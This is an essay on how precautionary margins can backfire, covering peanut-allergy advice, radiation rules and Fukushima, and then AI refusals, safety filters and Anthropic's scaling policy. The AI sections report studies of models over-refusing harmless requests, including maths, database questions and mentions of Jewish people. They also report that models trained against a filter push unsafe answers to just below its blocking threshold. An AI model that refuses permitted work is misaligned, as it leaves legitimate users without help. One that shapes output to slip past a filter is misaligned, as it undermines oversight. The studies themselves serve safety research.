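Doctors responded to a rise in peanut allergy in the 1990s by telling parents to keep peanuts away from babies. *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy* quotes official advice from 1998 that infants with a family history of allergies should avoid peanuts until they were three. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended the same age limit for high-risk infants. The advice seemed sensible because a baby can't react to a food he never eats, and doctors thought an immature immune system was more likely to become allergic. It also seemed to have almost no downside, since no baby needs peanuts.

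*Early Peanut Introduction for Allergy Prevention* reports that peanut allergy was ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain as among those in Israel. The two groups were genetically similar, but British parents typically kept peanuts away from small children. Israeli parents often gave their babies Bamba, a puffed corn snack with peanut butter, according to *Recent advances in understanding and preventing peanut and tree nut hypersensitivity*.

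Two countries differ in many ways besides snacks, so Du Toit and colleagues ran an experiment, the LEAP trial (Learning Early About Peanut Allergy), and published the results in 2015. They recruited 640 British infants aged 4 to 11 months who had severe eczema, egg allergy or both. They randomly assigned each infant to avoid peanut until age five or to eat it at least three times a week. The weekly amount was equivalent to about three teaspoons of peanut butter, according to *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy*. When the children were five, the researchers fed them peanut to test for allergy. *Prevention of Food Allergy* groups the results by how each infant's skin had reacted to peanut at the start of the trial.

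| Skin test at the start | Allergic at five after avoiding peanut | Allergic at five after eating peanut |
|---|---|---|
| No reaction | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Weak reaction | 35.3% | 10.6% |
| All infants | 17.2% | 3.2% |

Of 1,000 infants like these, we should expect 172 to become allergic if they avoid peanut and 32 if they eat it. So about four-fifths of the allergies in the first group would come from following the kind of advice doctors had given to prevent them. The protection lasted even when the children who had eaten peanut stopped for a year.

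Eating peanut also carried a risk. The researchers kept 76 babies out of the trial because strong skin reactions suggested they were already allergic. *The Role of Diet Diversity and Diet Indices on Allergy Outcomes* reports that seven of the others reacted to a first dose at enrolment: six of the 47 with a positive skin test and one of the 272 with a negative one. Avoiding peanut was therefore right for a small group of babies, most of whom a skin test can identify, but wrong for nearly all the others.

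By 2009, health authorities had withdrawn the advice to avoid peanut in infancy because they had no evidence that it worked, but they did not tell parents to introduce it early instead. After the LEAP trial, an international group of medical societies recommended giving peanut to high-risk infants between 4 and 11 months. In 2017, American guidelines extended early introduction to other infants.

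Allergy rates seem to have fallen since, though by less than in the trial. Gabryszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Early Food Introduction and Patterns of Food Allergy*, compared the records of American children under three from before and after the change. The share diagnosed with peanut allergy fell from 0.79% to 0.45%, but changes in how doctors test for allergy could explain some of the fall. A 2022 Australian study found that most parents in Melbourne had started giving peanut early, but allergy among one-year-olds had dropped only from 3.1% to 2.6%, which could be due to chance. Most babies are at much lower risk than those in LEAP, and many parents give peanut too late or too rarely to match the trial.

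The margins around bridges and fish stocks at least reduce the risk of harm, even if they are too wide or too narrow, whereas the peanut margin increased it. For most babies, eating no peanut was more dangerous than eating three teaspoons a week, but doctors had assumed that the risk rose with the amount eaten, so that none was safest. Parents would have done more harm by following the advice more closely. Researchers also discovered the mistake largely because Israeli parents had never followed the rule. If every country had adopted it, there would have been no healthier group of children to compare with.

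### Radiation and the rule of "as low as reasonably achievable"

High doses of radiation cause cancer, but at low doses the effect is too small to measure. Suppose 10,000 people each receive 0.1 rem, the most that an American nuclear facility may expose a member of the public to in a year. Radiation experts commonly assume about five fatal cancers for every 10,000 rem spread over a population, so they would expect this exposure to cause half a death. About 2,000 of these people will die of solid cancers anyway, and chance alone can easily move that number by 40.

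Regulators fill this gap with the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk measured at high doses falls in proportion to the dose, reaching zero only at zero dose, so no dose is entirely safe. As on a road, somebody then has to choose the hazard line. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) chose its present limit for workers, 5 rem a year, so that their risk of dying from radiation would be about the same as the risk of dying at work in other industries.

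For some 50 years American operators have also had to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when they are already below the limit. This rule addresses the problem of a buffer only moving the edge, because a company that runs right up to the limit hasn't yet complied.

It is difficult to say what is reasonable. If the linear model is right, avoiding one rem does the same good at any dose, so a regulator can set a single price for each rem avoided. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) gives the NRC's example of $5,200 per person-rem (one rem to one person) in 2014 dollars, or about $10 million for each death avoided. At that price, extra shielding that costs $100,000 is worth building if it saves workers 25 person-rem, but not if it saves them 10.

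In practice many companies spend much more. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains in *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* that their own benchmarks vary widely and generally far exceed its figure. A plant that pays $50,000 per person-rem spends $100 million for each death it avoids. The Commission blames the vague standard and the threat of enforcement, which made companies adopt any available way to reduce a dose, however small the benefit. They are like the haulier who stays well below 30 tons because he can't predict how the court will rule.

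### The evacuation of Fukushima and the price of electricity

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and more than 150,000 people left the area. More than 50 hospital patients died during the evacuation or soon after, some from cold and dehydration. Local panels in Fukushima prefecture have attributed about 2,300 deaths, mostly among the elderly, to the disaster's indirect effects.

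Fear of radiation does not account for all 2,300 deaths. The panels that decide whether families receive condolence money also count people who died because the earthquake or tsunami had made them homeless or interrupted their care. How people were evacuated also mattered. Nomura and colleagues (2013) found that death rates among evacuated nursing-home residents rose to about 2.7 times their earlier level, but the increase differed greatly between homes.

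The harm from the evacuation has to be weighed against the cancers it prevented. Using the linear model, Ten Hoeve and Jacobson (2012) estimated that the accident would cause about 130 cancer deaths worldwide, with a range from 15 to 1,100. That number would have been higher without the evacuation. Officials in March 2011 also couldn't know how much radiation would escape, or that the wind would carry most of it out to sea. Moving healthy families was reasonable, but it is much harder to defend putting bedridden patients on buses without medical care when they could have stayed indoors until ambulances came.

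Japan then gradually closed all its reactors and imported more fuel, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated that people in 21 large cities heated their homes less as a result, and that at least 1,280 of them died from cold between 2011 and 2014. The estimate comes from a statistical model of how prices, temperature and mortality move together, not from a count of individual deaths, and the government was also urging people to save electricity at the time. *Energy Saving May Kill*, a study of those campaigns by He and Tanaka, also found more deaths, mainly on very hot days, but attributed most of the drop in electricity use to the campaigns and not to prices.

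Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that closing the reactors was a mistake. The government wanted to prevent another meltdown, and a fair comparison would include the chance of one. Whatever the result, the closures killed people in a way that the public debate hardly considered.

### The American review of the radiation rules

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the linear model of radiation risk and the rule that doses be kept "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), and to consider fixed limits instead. On 1 July 2026 the commission proposed to keep the model and drop ALARA. It found no scientific consensus on a safe threshold and no better model, but concluded that excessive caution about very low doses may, by holding back nuclear power, do more harm than the doses themselves.

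Under the proposal, operators would have to train workers who are likely to receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor the doses of those likely to receive more than 0.5 rem. The limit of 5 rem would stay, but a worker could receive up to 10 rem in one year if the total over five years stayed within 25 rem. Operators could also disregard doses to the public below a quarter of the limit, and apply for higher public limits case by case.

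Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, compared ALARA to telling drivers on a 55 mph road to go "as slow as reasonably achievable", according to Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). The comparison is less damaging to ALARA than he thinks, because many American states do require drivers to go no faster than is reasonable for the conditions, even when the posted limit is higher. He is right that a designer choosing the thickness of a wall needs a number. But the NRC could have provided one by making the price per person-rem binding, and still kept ALARA.

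Critics expect radiation doses to rise towards the legal limits if the rule is eliminated. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, told Texas Public Radio that companies would lose their incentive to keep up protective practices. When McDermott (2026) asked the NRC about rising doses for *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, the agency answered that its limits are well below the levels associated with health effects. That is hard to reconcile with its own proposal, which cites an analysis that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 1 rem, a fifth of the limit for workers. Under the NRC's own model, a plant that lets doses rise towards the limit does harm even if it never exceeds it.

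Doses may not rise much at existing plants, which already have the shielding and work habits that limit exposure. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) notes that current licensees wouldn't have to change their programmes. The savings the NRC could quantify are also small, at about $10.5 million a year for the industry and its regulators. If each person-rem is valued at $5,200, about 2,000 extra person-rem a year would cancel those savings, which is a tenth of a rem each for 20,000 workers. The case for the change therefore depends on companies building more reactors, or building them sooner, a benefit the NRC did not quantify.

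The comment period closed on 31 August. In November the NRC completed a different rule under the same order, on licensing disputes (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). By early December it had not issued a final radiation rule. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA.

### Narrower versions of the principle

Philosophers who defend precaution mostly accept that it can't apply to every risk. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), limits it to cases that meet certain conditions:

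- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The risky option could end in catastrophe, and that possibility is realistic.
- People would lose little that they care about by choosing the cautious option.

These conditions avoid Sunstein's paralysis because they exclude any case in which caution itself could be disastrous. But the third is easy to misjudge. In 2000 almost any paediatrician would have agreed, wrongly, that a baby loses nothing by avoiding peanuts.

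Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) addresses the risks that precautions create by requiring proportionality. The standard of evidence used to justify a precaution must not also justify rejecting it, and among the measures that pass this test, the less costly ones are preferable. Suppose a plausible mechanism for harm is enough evidence to keep peanuts from babies. Researchers had known for decades that feeding an animal a protein can prevent an allergy to it, so there was also a plausible way for avoidance to cause harm. That standard therefore could not have supported the 2000 advice under Steel's requirement, and doctors would have needed better evidence for one side or the other.

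A different reply is that unnecessary precautions are rare in practice. Hansen and Tickner (2013), writing for the European Environment Agency, examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and concluded that only four were. In many of the others, the danger was real or scientists were still debating it. This is good evidence against the critics' lists, but it doesn't show how often precautions in general are mistaken, partly because people seldom keep studying a substance after a ban. It also doesn't address Sunstein's question, because precautions against real dangers can still cause harm, as they did with peanut allergy and radiation.

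### Comparing the two errors

A regulator who is considering a margin can go wrong by permitting something harmful or by forbidding something harmless. If *p* is the chance that the conduct is harmful, forbidding it does less expected harm when

**p × loss from wrongly permitting > (1 − p) × loss from wrongly forbidding**

A regulator considering a precautionary ban has to compare the expected loss from permitting something harmful with the expected loss from banning something safe. Each loss is net of any benefits. For example, the loss from permitting a harmful pesticide is the damage it does minus the value of the crops it saves. If a ban would reduce output only a little, even a slight chance of disaster justifies it. When a ban could cause deaths, the regulator has to estimate both expected losses with equal care.

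The losses also depend on how long a mistake lasts. Suppose a new pesticide has a 10% chance of permanently ruining a lake, a net loss of 100, and banning it costs farmers 4 a year if it is harmless. If tests will settle the question in two years, a ban until then has an expected loss of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, which is less than the 0.1 × 100 = 10 expected from permission. If the tests take five years, the ban's expected loss rises to 18 and permission is better. A ban that can be lifted next year is therefore easier to justify than one that lasts for decades, and a regulator who bans something should also pay for research that could show the ban is wrong.

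The cautious choice is sometimes the harder one to reverse. Avoiding peanuts can leave a child with an allergy that usually lasts for life, whereas a baby who reacts to a first taste in a clinic usually recovers within hours. Patients near Fukushima could still have been moved after another day indoors, but a death on the evacuation bus could not be undone.

For radiation, the answer differs between old reactors and new ones. If workers' doses rise, a plant can tighten its procedures within a year, but it can hardly thicken the walls of a finished reactor. If the NRC is unsure how companies will respond, it would be safer to relax the rules on procedures before those on design. But the Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) reports that Nieh anticipates no major changes at existing reactors and thinks the new rule will instead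 influence the shielding and materials that companies choose for the next ones.

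## Refusals, filters and capability thresholds in AI

Companies that run AI models risk the regulator's two errors with every request. A model may answer a harmful request, and someone may get hurt, or it may refuse a harmless one and leave someone without help. Developers try to stay clear of harmful answers by training models to refuse and by filtering the models' output. Some companies also add safeguards to a whole model before anyone has shown that it is dangerous.

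### How refusals and filters work

A language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. To make it refuse harmful requests, developers collect examples of them, pair each with a refusal, and train the model on these pairs until it is likely to refuse similar requests. They usually mix in harmless requests with ordinary answers so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. Giving the refusals more weight in training makes the model more cautious.

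Many companies add a filter, a separate program called a classifier that reads the request and the answer and estimates the chance that the answer is unsafe. If the estimate reaches a threshold, say 0.5, the user sees a refusal message instead of the answer. The threshold is a rule line, and lowering it to 0.3 widens the margin, so the filter stops more harmful answers but also more harmless ones.

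### Answers at the filter's edge

Developers often train a model to avoid being blocked by its filter. Ball and Haupt argue in *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) that this tends to push answers towards the filter's boundary. If the filter blocks answers that score 0.5 or more, an answer that scores 0.8 only has to come down to 0.49 to reach the user. Filters make most of their mistakes near the boundary, where they rate an answer about as likely to be safe as unsafe.

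This kind of relocation is more dangerous than the haulier's because, if the filter's estimates are right, an answer that scores 0.49 has a 49% chance of being unsafe.

Ball and Haupt work out what an answer is worth at each level of risk. Let *t* be the chance that it is unsafe, and suppose the filter estimates *t* correctly and blocks the answer when *t* is at or above a threshold τ. A user who sees the answer gains *u*, and society loses 1 if the answer is unsafe. A user whose safe answer is blocked loses λ, and blocking an unsafe answer costs nothing. The expected value is then:

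- if the user sees the answer (*t* < τ): *u* − *t*
- if the filter blocks it (*t* ≥ τ): −(1 − *t*) × λ

If *u* is constant, the value of an answer below the threshold falls as *t*, the chance that it is unsafe, rises, because the user is more likely to receive something harmful. Above the threshold, the value rises with *t*, because the filter is less likely to have blocked a safe answer. This is the paper's Proposition 1, and it means that the value on each side is lowest near the threshold. With *u* and λ both at 1 and a threshold of 0.5, an answer with a 5% chance of being unsafe has a value of 0.95, and one with a 45% chance has a value of 0.55. The filter blocks answers above the threshold, so the value is −0.45 at 55% and −0.05 at 95%.

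In this example, moving an answer from 55% to 45% raises its value by a point, because the user now gets to read it. Training against the filter can therefore be worthwhile even if the answers end up near the edge, though it would be better to bring them down to 5%. Ball and Haupt didn't measure how strongly ordinary training pushes answers to the edge. They compared their method with models that had received no further training, not with models trained only to avoid being blocked.

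### A reward for staying away from the edge

Their method rewards a model for useful answers and for scores far from 0.5 in either direction:

**reward = *u* − *t* if *t* is below 0.5, and *u* + *t* if it is 0.5 or more**

The formula is lopsided because Ball and Haupt dropped a constant from its second half only. As a result, a blocked answer that is certainly unsafe earns a full point more than an equally useful answer that is certainly safe. Another version they tested, which uses only the filter's score, treats the two sides equally.

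They trained four models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary instructions, harmful questions and attempts to trick them. They then tested the models on 1,000 new requests with the filter on. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4 and for harmfulness from 0 to 3. A separate judge matters because a model trained against a filter may learn which harmful answers the filter misses.

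| Model | Helpfulness before | After, usefulness and filter | After, filter only | Harmfulness before | After, usefulness and filter | After, filter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 | 2.26 | 1.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.80 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

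With the full reward, all four models became less harmful on these tests. Helpfulness hardly changed, apart from a modest gain for the smallest model. The largest became slightly less helpful, but that could be chance.

The filter-only reward worked about as well for the three larger models, but the smallest ended up refusing almost everything. (Ball and Haupt attribute this collapse to the 7B model in their text, but their table shows it for the 0.5B model.) A refusal is about as far from the filter's boundary as an answer can be, so a model that refuses every request earns nearly the highest possible reward. A developer who rewards only distance from the boundary may therefore get a model that refuses too much to be useful.

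Ball and Haupt also tried training models to respond to harmful requests with more blatantly harmful answers, which should be easier for a filter to catch. The filter blocked 305 answers from the largest model, up from 33, but still missed some. Harmfulness rose for three of the four models, and helpfulness fell for all of them. Training a model to answer well on the unsafe side of the boundary is safe only if the filter hardly ever misses those answers.

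### What a wide refusal margin costs

Over-refusal means turning down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, show how severe this can be. They wanted a model that would refuse to write political propaganda or manipulative messages but still answer factual questions about an election. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on about 40,000 harmful political requests paired with refusals.

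The model refused 85% of harmful political requests, up from 9%. Its rate of unsafe answers on three tests of general harm, which weren't mainly about politics, fell from 26% to 0.14%. But it also wrongly refused 74% of the requests in XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 2%. López-Ávila and colleagues therefore don't claim that the model learned a general sense of what is harmful, since a model that refuses most requests will refuse most harmful ones.

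Pairs of requests on the same topic, one manipulative and one harmless, worked better. In a separate comparison, a model trained on refusals and general harmless examples refused 91.9% of the harmful requests in a set of new pairs and 32.9% of the harmless ones. Adding about 5,000 harmless requests from such pairs to its training lowered those rates to 87.7% and 4.2%.

If the model received equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, each extra harmful answer would come with about seven fewer wrongful refusals. If harmless requests outnumbered harmful ones by a hundred to one, the figure would be about 700. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the harmful answers can do. The risk of producing a manipulative campaign leaflet may well be worth taking, but the risk of producing instructions for a weapon would not be.

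Not every developer should expect the 74% either. ThinkSafe, a similar method that uses harmful requests of all kinds, reported wrongful refusals of only 1.2% on XSTest and unsafe answers averaging about 6% on the same three general tests. The political results come almost entirely from one model and one topic.

### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

A model can learn to associate refusal with the harmless parts of a request. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help making a video in which actors pose as satisfied customers. A model trained to refuse this may come to associate refusal with "create a video" or even "Can you help me", as well as with the deception.

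To test this, Xue and colleagues removed the harmful part of such requests and kept the rest. A version of Llama 3 altered to remove its refusals turned down 4% of the cleaned requests. After training on refusals alone, it turned down all of them. Adding general harmless examples to the training data reduced this only to 71%.

The cleaned requests then served as harmless examples. A set of 248 did much more to prevent over-refusal than about 22,000 general harmless examples.

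| Test | Before training | Trained with general harmless examples | Trained with matched harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database questions refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Harmless but dangerous-sounding requests refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests not refused | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The middle column is an extreme case, since no company would sell a model that refuses school maths, but it shows that a margin can cover requests that have nothing to do with the harm. A model that has learned to treat words such as "drop", "execute" and "inject" as signs of danger will fail database programmers first, because they use those words all day. The matched examples solve most of this problem but make the model somewhat less safe, and it still refuses more than half of the harmless requests that sound dangerous.

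Models can also apply the margin inconsistently. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) collected about 10,000 borderline but harmless requests, grouped so that those in each group meant nearly the same thing. Overall refusal rates ranged from 2% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62% for Llama 2 13B, and models often accepted one wording of a request and refused another. A user who gets such a refusal is in much the same position as the Washington teachers who couldn't tell what their oath required them to avoid.

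### Models that refuse more are not always safer

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) compared 21 models with downloadable weights and found almost no relationship between how often a model refuses and how many harmful requests it answers (a correlation of −0.03). Wider margins did not consistently make these models safer. The rates below come from OR-Bench, a large collection of requests that includes both harmful ones and harmless ones that sound risky.

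| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Airavata has a wide margin in the wrong place, while Qwen makes few errors of either kind. So a developer can often reduce one kind of error without increasing the other by training the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

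The audit doesn't show that a model can be made less cautious without answering more harmful requests. It compares different models from different companies, as early seat-belt researchers compared different states, and the better models may have had better training. When López-Ávila and Xue changed the training of a single model, refusing fewer harmless requests usually meant answering more harmful ones. The audit's two automated judges agreed closely about refusals but much less about which answers were harmful, so the last column is less certain than the one before it.

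Over-refusal also affects some groups more than others. Llama-3.1-8B refused about 16% of harmless requests that mentioned Jewish people, and the related Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Several models also protected people with disabilities from abuse less than they protected racial and religious groups. Training that makes a model more likely to refuse when a group is mentioned can shut members of that group out of ordinary conversations without protecting those who most need it.

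### Partial answers

A model can give a partial answer to a risky question instead of answering fully or refusing. If someone asks how a dangerous infection spreads, it can explain the general biology and how to avoid infection, but leave out laboratory procedures. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that increases with helpfulness and penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity. The reward is based on the model's answer rather than the user's intent, which is often impossible to know.

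GPT-5's safety training replaces a single line with a sliding scale, penalizing small mistakes lightly and grave ones heavily. Compared with o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse, GPT-5 was safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and considerably more helpful. Its mistakes were also less severe. These are OpenAI's own results, and GPT-5 differs from o3 in other ways, though the company also ran controlled experiments that pointed in the same direction.

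*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests models on sets of requests in which the task stays the same but the apparent purpose shifts from innocent to malicious. Some models looked safe on average but behaved inconsistently within a set. Some gave answers that left out specifics but were still unsafe. Others didn't recognize when a request called for a limited answer, or recognized it but didn't limit the answer. A partial answer requires more judgment than a refusal because the model has to decide which details would do harm.

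### Anthropic's buffer of 2023

Refusals and filters deal with one answer at a time. AI companies also set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a whole model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model reached ASL-3 if, for example, it would substantially increase the risk of someone using it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had to protect such a model against theft before training it further, and before releasing it, had to show that experts couldn't get seriously dangerous help from it.

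A model becomes more capable during training, and testing it takes time, so it could pass a threshold before anybody noticed. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to give early warning. It measured progress in effective compute, roughly the computing a model of the same ability would have needed without improvements in technique. It tested models each time effective compute grew fourfold, and aimed for a sixfold buffer between the warning and the threshold.

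Suppose the danger begins at 60 units of effective compute and the warning level is set six times lower, at 10. In the worst case, the company tests a model at 9.9 units, gets no warning, and doesn't test again until compute has grown fourfold, to 39.6. The model is then well past the warning level but still about a third below the danger level. With a buffer smaller than fourfold, the model could have gone from below the warning level to past the danger level between two tests.

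Anthropic expected to train models right up to the threshold set by the buffer. Under its policy, if all went well, it would end up with models that "just barely pass the test" for the next level, and would then pause unless the safeguards were ready. This does no harm as long as the company is right about where the danger begins. But the buffer was mainly meant to allow for errors in timing, and nobody knew how much effective compute would make a model dangerous. Anthropic also acknowledged in the policy that no test could establish the most a model was capable of.

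If a test gave a warning, the company could review whether the test was too cautious and write a new one. That is sensible when the test is bad, but it leaves the decision with an organisation that wants to continue, as happened at NASA.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance, which might miss new dangers or give a warning far too early. Instead it had to make a positive case that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold. It kept the fourfold interval but extended the time limit between full assessments from three months to six. The new rule put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to proceed, but readers could no longer check the distance against a number.

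### Stronger safeguards before anyone has shown danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that it did. Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" risk in biology without definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as "High" in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

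The case for acting early is partly that proof may come too late. The most direct proof that a model can help somebody make a weapon is that somebody has made one, and the tests that companies use instead can't show that a model lacks an ability. A company can also loosen a filter within weeks if the model turns out to be harmless. Finally, companies need practice to run safeguards well, and it is better to get that practice before the safeguards are essential.

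A rule that requires safeguards whenever a company can't rule out a dangerous capability is easy to trigger. As models improve, they will do well on any easy test long before they are dangerous, so in practice the threshold is the point where the tests stop giving a clear answer. That point may be close to the danger or a long way below it. If the company never returns to the question, a provisional safeguard becomes permanent without anyone having shown that it was needed.

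Filtering mistakes mostly affect legitimate users in biology and security. If a filter wrongly blocks only 0.3% of all requests, but all of those mistakes fall within the 2% of requests that concern biology, it blocks 15% of biology requests. A vaccine researcher may need to ask how a virus infects cells, and a security tester has to look for the same weaknesses in her employer's network that an attacker would. A filter that checks only the question can't reliably distinguish these users from the people it is meant to stop.

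A company can reduce this loss by checking who is asking. The 2023 policy already allowed for a small group of vetted researchers to use abilities that might help with cancer research but also cause harm. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic gives trusted users exemptions from its filters. This is better than lowering the margin for everyone, but it works best for people at large institutions that can pass the checks. A student or someone defending a small charity's website may need the help just as much but have nobody to vouch for them.

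Early action is easier to justify for some safeguards than for others. ASL-3 also includes protection against theft of the model. This costs the company money and causes its staff some inconvenience, but it doesn't stop users from getting answers, so there is little reason to wait for proof before adopting it.

### The end of the pledge to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models' capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptably low. In February 2026, Anthropic stopped treating this as a commitment it would keep whatever its competitors did.

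Anthropic's reason resembles the problem ministers face when they divide up the mackerel catch. The danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If one pauses while others go ahead, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the forefront. The company said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also found its fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for models not yet built.

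The new policy separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and a published list of safety goals that are explicitly not hard commitments. It still promises to delay in two situations, both of which involve models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress:

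- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

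These promises don't cover the situation that seems most likely, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The company may still choose to wait, but it hasn't said it will. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, still includes an appendix on competitors.

The argument for the change is strong if one company pausing alone would achieve nothing. A pause that lets a more reckless company take the lead could leave everyone less safe, and a promise that a company expects to break is worth little. The new policy does at least require the company to say when it thinks its models pose a serious risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models would create much the same risk anyway.

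But every developer can make the same argument about the others, just as each fishing nation can point to its neighbours' quotas. A pledge to pause restrains a company only when it would otherwise want to continue, which is also when a competitor is likely to be close behind, and the company itself judges how close. The old pledge also gave people inside Anthropic a reason to finish safeguards on time, because an unfinished safeguard could stop a training run. Anthropic counts that pressure among the policy's successes and hopes that public goals will replace it, but missing a public goal would embarrass the company without requiring it to stop work.
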